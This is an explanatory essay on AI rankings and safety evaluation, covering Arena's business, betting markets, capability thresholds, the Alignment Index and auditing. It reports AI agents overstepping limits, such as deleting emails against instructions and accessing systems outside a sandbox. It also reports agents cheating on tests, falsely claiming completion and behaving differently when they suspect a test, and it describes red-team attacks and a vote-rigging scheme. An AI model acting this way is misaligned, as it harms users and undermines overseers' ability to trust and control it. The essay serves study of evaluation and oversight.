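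A developer can also benefit from paying even if Arena treats every vote correctly. On 2 October 2026, Arena described a way to train image models on 5 million of its own votes. This training took FLUX.2-dev to second place on Arena's text-to-image board. An earlier training experiment by Singh and colleagues had suggested a similar effect for text models. Developers can therefore buy feedback from the people who decide the rank, though not the rank itself. The ranking would still reflect voters' preferences accurately, but it would favour companies that could afford to study them.

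Arena also now has its own product in the contest, a router called Max that passes each task to whichever AI model seems best suited to it. The latest version came out on 12 October 2026, and Arena advertises Max as matching the top models in Agent Arena at 37% lower cost. This gives the company a second reason to care about the results, since it competes with some of its customers on a leaderboard it runs.

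To find out whether payment affects ranks, researchers would need to know who the customers are and when they signed up. They could then check whether companies rose on Arena after becoming customers without also rising on independent tests. They could also compare how many private tests and battles customers and non-customers received, and check whether changes to the scoring method tended to help customers. Arena would mainly need to add a dated list of customers and a full record of battles to what it already publishes.

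No evidence published so far shows that a payment changed a score. The best evidence of unequal treatment is Singh and colleagues' finding that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data. But their study ended in April 2025, five months before AI Evaluations went on sale, so those sales can't have caused the imbalance. Arena attributes it to larger companies submitting more models. That is probably a large part of the explanation, but someone should repeat the count now that Arena has paying customers.

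### Exams and games have sponsors too

Rankings based on answer keys instead of votes have the same problem. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Epoch first disclosed the funding on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Most people, including some of the mathematicians who had written the problems, heard about the funding only in January 2025. Epoch explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role before o3's announcement, and admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians.

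OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch arranged to hold back the solutions to about 50 problems as a check. When it tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. That score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have used more computing power for the announced result, and Epoch had updated the problem set. But most readers in December didn't know who had paid for the test or who had seen the answers, and they needed that information to judge the result.

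Google has owned Kaggle since 2017, so Google's models play in Game Arena contests that a Google subsidiary runs. The results don't look rigged, since an OpenAI model won the first chess knockout and Gemini 3 Pro came eighth out of ten at poker. Chess also leaves an organiser less discretion than a vote does, because anyone can replay the moves, but the organiser still chooses the games, the rules and the entrants.

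Scale AI's Showdown combines several of these interests. Scale sells training data to AI developers. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, three months before Showdown opened. Like Arena, Showdown relies on unpaid votes. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), a product manager says contributors see taking part as a perk because they get free access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month.

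Arena still seems to have direct competitors, although The Next Web wrote in June 2026 that it had none left after a similar startup, Yupp, closed in March. They include Showdown and Design Arena, another voting site. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Design Arena was earning $60 million a year in July 2026. Sacra says most of this came from a small number of AI developers, which paid for private evaluations, data on people's preferences and tests on launch day. A voting site that depends on so few customers would find it hard to offend one of them. If Arena's revenue is similarly concentrated, its promise of neutrality will be hardest to keep when a major customer does badly in its rankings.

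### Bets on first place

Bettors, as well as developers, have money at stake. Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets, let people trade contracts on which company will have the best AI model. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) reported that trading in AI contracts had risen to around $20 million in August 2025.

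This is direct evidence that the audience for rankings extends well beyond people who build or buy AI models, but weaker evidence of that audience's size. The $20 million also includes bets on other AI questions, such as whether regulation would pass, and trading volume counts the same money each time it changes hands. Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi since the start of the year and made $170,000. If he traded at a steady pace, he would account for about 2% of the volume in a month when trading totaled $20 million.

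Early that August, McCoy noticed that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour OpenAI's new GPT-5. He bet $4,500 on Google's Gemini to be "Best AI This Month" and made $10,000 within hours. That profit required the price of his contracts to more than triple, for example from 25 cents to about 80. He sold once other bettors had come to agree with him, without waiting for the month's final ranking. He profited by reading the table more carefully than other people, which he could have done without using either model.

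Bettors profit from reading a contract carefully because it needs an exact rule for choosing the winner. Polymarket settled its 2025 contracts by the highest score on Arena's text board at noon in New York on the last day of the month. Kalshi uses the same board, under separate rules. A bet on the "best AI" is therefore a bet on what one column of that board shows at a set time.

Polymarket's rule was to break ties alphabetically. If a Google model and an xAI model tied for first, the people who had bet on Google would win. Ties are plausible because Arena publishes scores as whole numbers.

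Style control, the correction for length and formatting, can also determine which bettors get paid. Suppose that model A scores 1,510 without the correction and 1,495 with it, while model B scores 1,500 either way. From the same votes, a contract that uses uncorrected scores pays people who bet on A, and one that uses corrected scores pays people who bet on B. Polymarket has offered both kinds. Someone who reads the default table without checking which scores the contract uses could easily bet on the wrong model.

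Betting also gives strangers a reason to interfere with the ranking. Imagine a model is one point behind the leader on the last day of the month, and contracts on it cost 30 cents. A trader who buys 50,000 of them for $15,000 will make $35,000 if the model finishes first. If the model has 40,000 votes, roughly 230 extra wins would raise it by two points. The trader can't choose which models appear, so if this one comes up in one battle out of 50, getting those wins would take about 11,500 battles. The profit would still be about $3 per battle, and software could do the work if it could recognise the model and get past Arena's checks.

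In practice the profit would probably be smaller, because buying so many contracts would push up the price. The example shows that a bettor could have a motive, not that anyone has acted on it. The motive is strongest when two models are almost tied, which is also when a few votes matter most.

Some people could profit by trading on inside knowledge, without manipulating any votes. Before the public knows a model exists, its developer's employees may know from private tests that it is likely to take first place. Arena's staff know about planned changes to the scoring method.

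A contract that split the payout among everyone who bet on a company with a model that could plausibly be first would remove some of these problems. The market could identify those companies from the rank spreads that Arena already publishes. On the autumn 2026 board, people who had bet on Google or Meta would have shared the money.

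## The evidence that safety decisions rest on

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it, which safeguards to add and who may use it. The developer can't make these decisions from the model's place in a ranking. A family that learns its tap water is the third cleanest in the county still doesn't know whether to drink it, because that depends on how much lead the water contains.

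Ranking models by safety doesn't show whether any of them is safe enough. Suppose researchers give five models 100 tasks that would help someone build a weapon, and experts consider a model too dangerous if it completes more than 20. If the models complete 31, 36, 44, 52 and 60 tasks, all five are too dangerous, including the one ranked safest. If they complete 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12, all five are safe enough, including the one ranked last. The ranking is the same in both cases. Arena's ratings have this problem too, because they are purely relative.

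Comparisons still have some use. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, holding back another one prevents less harm. A developer can also reasonably test a model less if it is clearly weaker than one already in use, and Anthropic sometimes skips its most laborious tests on such models. But this is reasonable only if someone has shown that the stronger model was safe enough.

The decision also covers who can use a model and with which safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it was withholding the model from general release because of its capabilities. In November, it released one model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser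 ones. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when Fable blocks a request in either field, an older Claude model answers instead. A single leaderboard score for the model can't show which customers should get which form.

### From a threshold to a safeguard

Several developers have published frameworks that tie precautions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed to add safeguards or to stop. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the report on tests and safeguards released with the model in September, shows how the policy applies to chemical and biological weapons.

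A model crosses the first threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it could replace the world-leading specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic then chose tests for each threshold and set a mark above which it would consider a result notable:

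| Threshold | Test | Mark | Mythos 5.1's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| CB-1 | Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| CB-1 | Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety checks | All 10 target viruses | 1 of 10 |
| CB-2 | Designing and predicting RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Passed |
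| CB-2 | Predicting which altered virus shells will work | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

These marks don't change when a rival company releases a better model. Anthropic also ran several of the tests on a version with its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses to answer gets a low score even if it could answer correctly. A public leaderboard usually tests the product as customers get it. That is right for choosing a product, but it can understate what a model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards.

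Anthropic had difficulty determining whether Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-1, so it applied the safeguards as if the model had. Software checks requests as they arrive and blocks dangerous ones, and Anthropic decides who is exempt. The company pays people who report ways around the blocks, prepares to respond quickly when someone finds one, and protects the model against theft. It rates the remaining risk as low but not negligible.

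Mythos 5.1 scored above the marks set for both automated CB-2 tests, yet Anthropic decided it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. The company's main evidence was the judgment of specialists who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help. They rated that help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights that few experts could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, which meant help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. The model seldom produced new ideas, and it made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

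Another exercise gave some evidence for the opposite conclusion. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the two teams with plant-disease specialists, and the best of the other three teams beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to prove much, but this is the kind of substitution for expertise that CB-2 is meant to catch. Anthropic judged that the model was below CB-2 but still gave it wider biology safeguards than it had given weaker models.

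Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations and might have taken its place on a leaderboard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still placed it on the same side of both thresholds as Mythos 5.1 and reported the same biology safeguards.

### What Anthropic cited for Mythos 5.2

The biology evidence for Mythos 5.2 was similar. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise that gave participants 16 hours to work on one of two scientific problems. In one group, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would be impossible in that time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model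 was below CB-2.

Mowshowitz agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic never states what higher number would have changed it. This is a serious weakness, because if 15 working days isn't enough, an outsider can't tell whether 30 would be. A model could also become dangerous through a series of modest improvements, none of which seemed decisive. A fixed number could mislead too, as the automated tests for CB-2 show, but Anthropic could at least state beforehand which combination of results would change its decision.

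Anthropic kept its "low" rating for the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's wishes. Some of the evidence came from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the model. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases the rating on eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, rather than on a formula applied to such percentages. Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" that summer because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because a model had reached a particular score.

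A public leaderboard comes closest to influencing a rating at a third threshold, which concerns AI research itself. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up the company's progress. As evidence of dramatic acceleration, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. It tracks that pace partly with an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Mythos 5.1 scored 162, with a 95% interval of 158 to 169. Anthropic uses the index to check whether scores are rising faster than before, so which company is ahead doesn't matter for this purpose.

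The rest of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 came from inside Anthropic. Staff had used the model for their own research and did not think it was close to replacing them. On a test of diagnosing real engineering problems from Anthropic's past, it scored below 85%, and Anthropic would expect at least that score from a model able to replace its researchers. The company had stopped relying on its older automated tests because models now beat the best human results on them. Anthropic took some of the scores for rival companies' models from public leaderboards, but it did not cite any leaderboard rank as a reason for its risk ratings.

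For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also published findings from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. On 5 November, METR published a much larger, partly redacted study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The study estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

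Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should therefore have treated the threshold as crossed. The central estimate is slightly below the threshold of 2. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for three-quarters of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.75. But the plausible range extends well above 2, so nobody can confidently rule out that the threshold has been crossed.

Anthropic also has a lot of discretion. It writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results, and in August it revised the thresholds for AI research and for new weapons. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card's risk chapter, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment. Such an assessment can include evidence that a single test misses, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

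### A public measure made for assessing risk

METR also publishes a measure of ability in absolute units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR first times people on a set of tasks, then has the model attempt the same tasks. The original method fits a curve to the results:

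P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. A new competitor doesn't change the horizons of existing models, so a developer could tie a safeguard to a fixed horizon, such as one month.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. It also estimates that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months.

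A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a model can work reliably for 27 hours. If β is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours, and 99% of those that take 16 minutes. The figure applies best to work that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

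The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Evaluators can rank models using any tasks on which some do better than others, but to show that a model is not dangerous, they need tasks that it fails, and they are running out of them. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR had to rely partly on other evidence to judge that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks.

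New tasks are expensive because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. Having two specialists complete 50 tasks that are ten times as long would take 32,000 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work.

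People also quote time horizons much as they quote leaderboard scores. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) describes a tech world that sometimes seems to be waiting eagerly for the next update to METR's time-horizon graph. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople constantly reposting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers.

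Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such extrapolations with companies' data on their own use of AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is stronger evidence against applying the graph to all office work than against METR's measurements, because benchmark tasks are tidier than the work inside a company. A measure designed to assess risk can evidently become a contest for attention too.

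### When the model suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The 96% figure does not measure how often the model was convinced it was being evaluated, or how often it behaved differently as a result.

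Anthropic tried to get closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. It used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for tests in which the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema finds Anthropic's wording unclear and objects that the company barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

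That missing estimate could change what a safety score means. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20 of 1,000 test cases, a rate of 2%, and suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference, 2% is a fair estimate of how often it breaks the rule in general. If the model never breaks the rule when it is suspicious, all 20 violations come from the other 40 cases, and the rate when it isn't suspicious is 50%.

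A perfect score has the same weakness. With no violations in 1,000 cases, a 95% interval would put the true violation rate below about 0.3%. If only the 40 cases where the model did not suspect a test are informative, the upper limit rises to about 7%.

The test could also overstate rule-breaking, if a model breaks rules in a scenario because it can tell that nothing is at stake. If the model suspects a test just as often when working for customers, its test behaviour may carry over to ordinary use. Evaluators would need to know how often it suspects a test during ordinary use, and how its behaviour changes when it doesn't suspect one. Until then, Mythos 5.2's 3.1% in the sandbox is better evidence of how it behaves when it may suspect a test than of how it behaves in general.

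### A safety choice that cost points

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. The safer version would rank lower on a leaderboard for hacking ability, so a company that cared only about its rank would have left the material in.

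Moonshot had a good reason to act during training, because it planned to let anyone download the model. People who run a model on their own computers can remove the checks that a company would apply to requests on its own servers. Adding an ability that the model never learned is harder, although someone with enough data and computing power could do it by training the model further.

The safety measure lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%. Moonshot therefore still released a model far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Whether 81% is acceptable depends on which attacks the tasks represent and how well potential victims can defend themselves, so the score can't support a decision without a threshold.

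### What an auditor would need

Developers may soon have less freedom to judge themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.

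Anyone can rank models by comparing their answers, but an auditor needs access to the company. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. It also had ten working days to test the model and read its reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning is especially useful because it can show how the model got its score. In 2025, evaluators used software that reviewed GPT-5's reasoning to help them find many cases of the model cheating on tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review also helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

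Even this access doesn't amount to an audit of a safety decision. METR (2026) says in its report on Opus 5.5 that it wasn't trying to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. METR worked without pay, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. To check compliance, an auditor would need the exact threshold, every relevant result, a version of the model without safeguards, and the internal measures that Anthropic redacts from its public reports. The auditor would also need to be free to publish a conclusion that the company dislikes.

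The six companies have to hire their auditors a month before the accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, the auditors will have little to check the companies against except the companies' own policies.

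## Public rankings of safety and alignment

People who want to know which AI model is safest are more likely to look for a ranking than to read an auditor's report on an AI company, and several organisations now publish rankings. Some rank models by how they behave at work or under attack, while others grade companies or grade models' answers to dangerous requests.

### The Arena Alignment Index

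Arena introduced its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026, alongside its latest funding round. It compared 27 models using 90,000 sessions in which people gave AI agents real work. According to IT之家, the index covers three kinds of failure. An unauthorised action is something the user didn't ask for, such as deleting a file. A false attribution credits a statement or fact to the wrong source. A deceptive completion is a false claim to have finished the task.

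Unauthorised actions by AI agents can do damage within minutes. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), it began deleting emails anyway and kept going when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it apparently lost her instruction while condensing her much larger real inbox to fit its working memory.

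Arena's index is more likely to catch such failures than a small artificial test, because its users bring their own work. Real tasks also give a model less reason to suspect it is being tested. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used 8,600 real coding transcripts partly for this reason. But it warns that its comparisons between models are unreliable, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. Agent Arena largely solves that problem by assigning models at random.

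Arena's summary names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 as among the highest-scoring models. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, but someone who read only the summary could easily assume that Claude came second. Naming one model from each of three companies gives all three something to advertise.

The labels depend on judges, who decide whether each session contains a failure. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) summarises a revision of 17 November that aimed to catch more implicit failures. Arena reviewed sessions more broadly, clarified what counts as a failure and introduced independent judging from several labs. With so many sessions, the judges are probably AI models. If so, using models from several labs should reduce the effect of their preference for their own answers. The rankings stayed broadly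 the same after the revision, which is reassuring about the order of the models, though judges from different labs may still miss the same failures.

### How much a failure rate can show

If Arena spread its 90,000 sessions evenly, each model would have about 3,300. A failure rate of 0.89% would then rest on about 30 sessions, with a 95% margin of:

1.96 × √(0.0089 × 0.9911 / 3,300) = 0.0032, or about 0.3 percentage points

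The true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 1.2%. The data would clearly separate this model only from models with rates below about 0.5% or above about 1.4%, so many models with neighbouring ranks could be tied.

That margin accounts for chance but not for the judges' mistakes, which matter a lot when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails in 0.5% of sessions, and the judges catch 80% of those failures but also wrongly flag 0.5% of the good sessions. They will report a failure rate of about 0.9%, and more than half of the sessions they flag will be fine. If they flag one model slightly more readily than another because of its writing style, the order of the two models could change.

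The risk also depends on the length of the session. In one week that Arena (2026) analysed, agents made an average of about 16.5 tool calls (such as running a command or searching the web) per session, but more than 3,400 sessions had very long chains of calls. If every call carried an independent 0.05% risk of an unauthorised action, a session with 16 calls would have a 0.8% chance of including one, and a session with 200 calls would have a 9.5% chance. Long sessions may be riskier still if the agent forgets its instructions, as Yue's apparently did. A company that plans to give agents long jobs therefore shouldn't rely on an average over all sessions.

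Failure rates also vary widely with the test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling, in which an agent misleadingly claims success, in 1.8% of sessions in its public dataset. In October 2026, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs, according to SmarterArticles. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to test whether they would go beyond the permitted scope. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

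These results are compatible because the tests used different tasks and counted different failures. An impossible task gives a model a strong reason to break the rules, so it can reveal a tendency that rarely appears in ordinary work. But a rate from one of these tests doesn't predict how often a model will overstep in a different job.

The worst failures may be too rare to appear in a ranking. Anthropic (2026) scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems, and later found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed. If such incidents occurred on Arena at the rate found by the scan, one in 47,000, a model with 3,300 sessions would have a 93% chance of showing none.

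Investigators need to individually examine cases in which AI agents act against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 clear cases and scores each for how far the agent overreached and how much it deceived people; 25 involve both. The list can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, because it includes only incidents that someone noticed and documented. But a safety team can use it to see what an agent has already done, which an average score does not show.

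### What a buyer, a developer and a regulator could decide

A company that expects to run 10,000 similar sessions a month could use a failure rate of 0.89% to plan for roughly 60 to 120 failures. It might keep backups and require a person to approve every deletion. It could also reject a model that is clearly worse than the others, but it would have little reason to pay more for one that ranks two places higher.

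The company would still have to work out how much harm each failure could do. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), users have been able to connect Gmail, Google Drive and other services to Arena's agents since 27 October. An unwanted deletion might now destroy someone's real email instead of a practice file, so the harm could increase even if the failure rate stayed the same.

A developer could compare a new model with its predecessor, but small improvements are hard to detect. If the measured rate fell from 0.89% to 0.6%, the developer would need about 6,700 sessions with each version for the 95% confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero. The failed sessions would probably be more useful than the score. Engineers might learn what triggers the behaviour by reading thirty transcripts in which an agent falsely claims to have run a check.

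A regulator couldn't use the index to decide whether a model is safe to release. Ordinary users rarely test whether a model would help them make a weapon, and a few thousand sessions can't rule out rare disasters. A regulator could still use the index to notice a rising rate of unauthorised deletions and ask developers to explain it. Setting a legal limit on the rate would be riskier, because developers could then train their models to satisfy Arena's judges.

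### When a safety score follows capability

A model may credit a quotation to the wrong person out of confusion rather than dishonesty. In that case, a more capable model would make fewer such errors even if nobody had worked on its honesty. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues use the title term to describe presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety.

Their test starts by combining many capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score for each model. The weights are chosen to capture as much as possible of the difference between models. Ren and colleagues then rank the models by this score and by a safety benchmark, and calculate how closely the two rankings agree:

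r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), measures how closely a safety ranking matches a capability ranking, where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the five most capable models, in order, rank 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th for safety. Four of them have moved by one place, so the sum of d² is 4 and r is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. With a correlation this high, the safety ranking adds little to the capability ranking.

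In the 2024 results, the correlation with capability was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and about 0.6 for Chatbot Arena. It was about −0.5 for MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether models behave unethically in text-based games, so more capable models tended to behave worse. It was about −0.9 for WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons. The models tested are now old, and the figures could be very different today.

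A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Someone who asks a chatbot about drug doses is safer with an accurate one, whether its accuracy comes from safety work or from more training. A high correlation only weakens the claim that the test measures something separate from capability. A low correlation tells us even less about what the test measures, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

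Ren and colleagues later developed MASK, a test published in 2025 that separates honesty from accuracy. It first establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else. A model that says something false because it believes it is inaccurate but not dishonest. More capable models were more accurate but not more honest, a difference that a test like TruthfulQA could easily have hidden.

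The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that now includes MASK. The index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test measures a model's willingness to answer hazardous virology questions, and another measures its overconfidence on difficult exam questions. In an equally weighted average, a 30-point drop in the overconfidence score would cancel out a 30-point rise in the virology score, a trade that few people deciding whether to release a model would accept.

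*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Models that did well on some behaviours tended to do well on others, which the paper attributes partly to a general alignment factor. But Kearns's work on benchmarks suggests that a factor like this can turn out to be mostly model size. *Behavioural AI Safety Evaluations*, a public leaderboard that also covers 37 behaviours, reports a correlation of 0.84 between its AI judge and human judges. It also explains how many scenarios it needs to detect a difference, which few leaderboards do.

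Arena says that alignment is improving from one generation of models to the next, but capability is improving too. The Alignment Index differs from the capability rankings, since Claude Fable came ninth on it although version 5.1 was near the top of Epoch's index that autumn. Researchers could properly check how closely alignment and capability scores are related by applying Ren and colleagues' test to all 27 models.

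### Grades for companies and grades for answers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades companies instead of models. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, eight experts assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company got better than a D in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or surpasses people.

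Letter grades solve part of the problem with ranking, because every company can fail. The separate grade for existential safety also shows a weakness that an average could hide. But the experts rely heavily on public documents and companies' survey answers, so a company that publishes a careful safety plan may do better than one that has good practices but says little about them.

Company grades are useful to a job applicant choosing an employer, or to a legislator looking for a weakness shared across the industry. They can't show whether a particular model is safe to release, because a careful company can still build a dangerous model. The institute that issues the grades also has a cause to promote, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good reason to read the evidence behind them.

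MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for testing the speed of AI hardware, launched the AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark uses about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons publishes half of the prompts for practice and keeps the rest secret for the official test. AI evaluators decide whether each model's answer breaks the benchmark's rules.

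AILuminate has five grades. To earn "Excellent", a model must give acceptable answers at least 99.9% of the time, which is an absolute standard. The other grades depend on how many bad answers the model gives compared with a reference built from openly available models. A "Good" model gives between half and one and a half times as many bad answers as the reference, and a "Fair" model gives up to three times as many.

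A relative grade can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the reference gives 240 bad answers to 12,000 prompts and a model gives 200. The model is graded "Good" because it gives 0.83 times as many bad answers as the reference. If MLCommons later switched to a better reference that gave only 120, the same model would have 1.67 times as many and drop to "Fair". A relative grade is reasonable if a buyer wants to know whether a model keeps up with the industry, but less so if the buyer wants to know how often it will give a child dangerous advice.

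A model could give 12 bad answers to 12,000 prompts and still earn MLCommons's top grade, "Excellent," even if all 12 were instructions for making a weapon. MLCommons also reports results by hazard, so a careful buyer could discover the problem. A model that refused every request would be useless but would get a perfect score.

The first version of AILuminate sent models single prompts and didn't try to trick them, although criminals will. In October 2025, MLCommons published a draft test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

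### A crowd that looks for faults

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public red-teaming contests, in which people compete to make AI systems break their rules. The UK AI Security Institute supported a large contest on AI agents in spring 2025. Gray Swan passes findings to developers and government institutes.

*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes testing 50 agents from ten labs. Participants caused about 60,000 violations, or one in every 25 chats. In some cases they could make agents post passwords on social media or erase a user's home directory. Between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models, so an attacker who finds a weakness in one product may be able to use it elsewhere.

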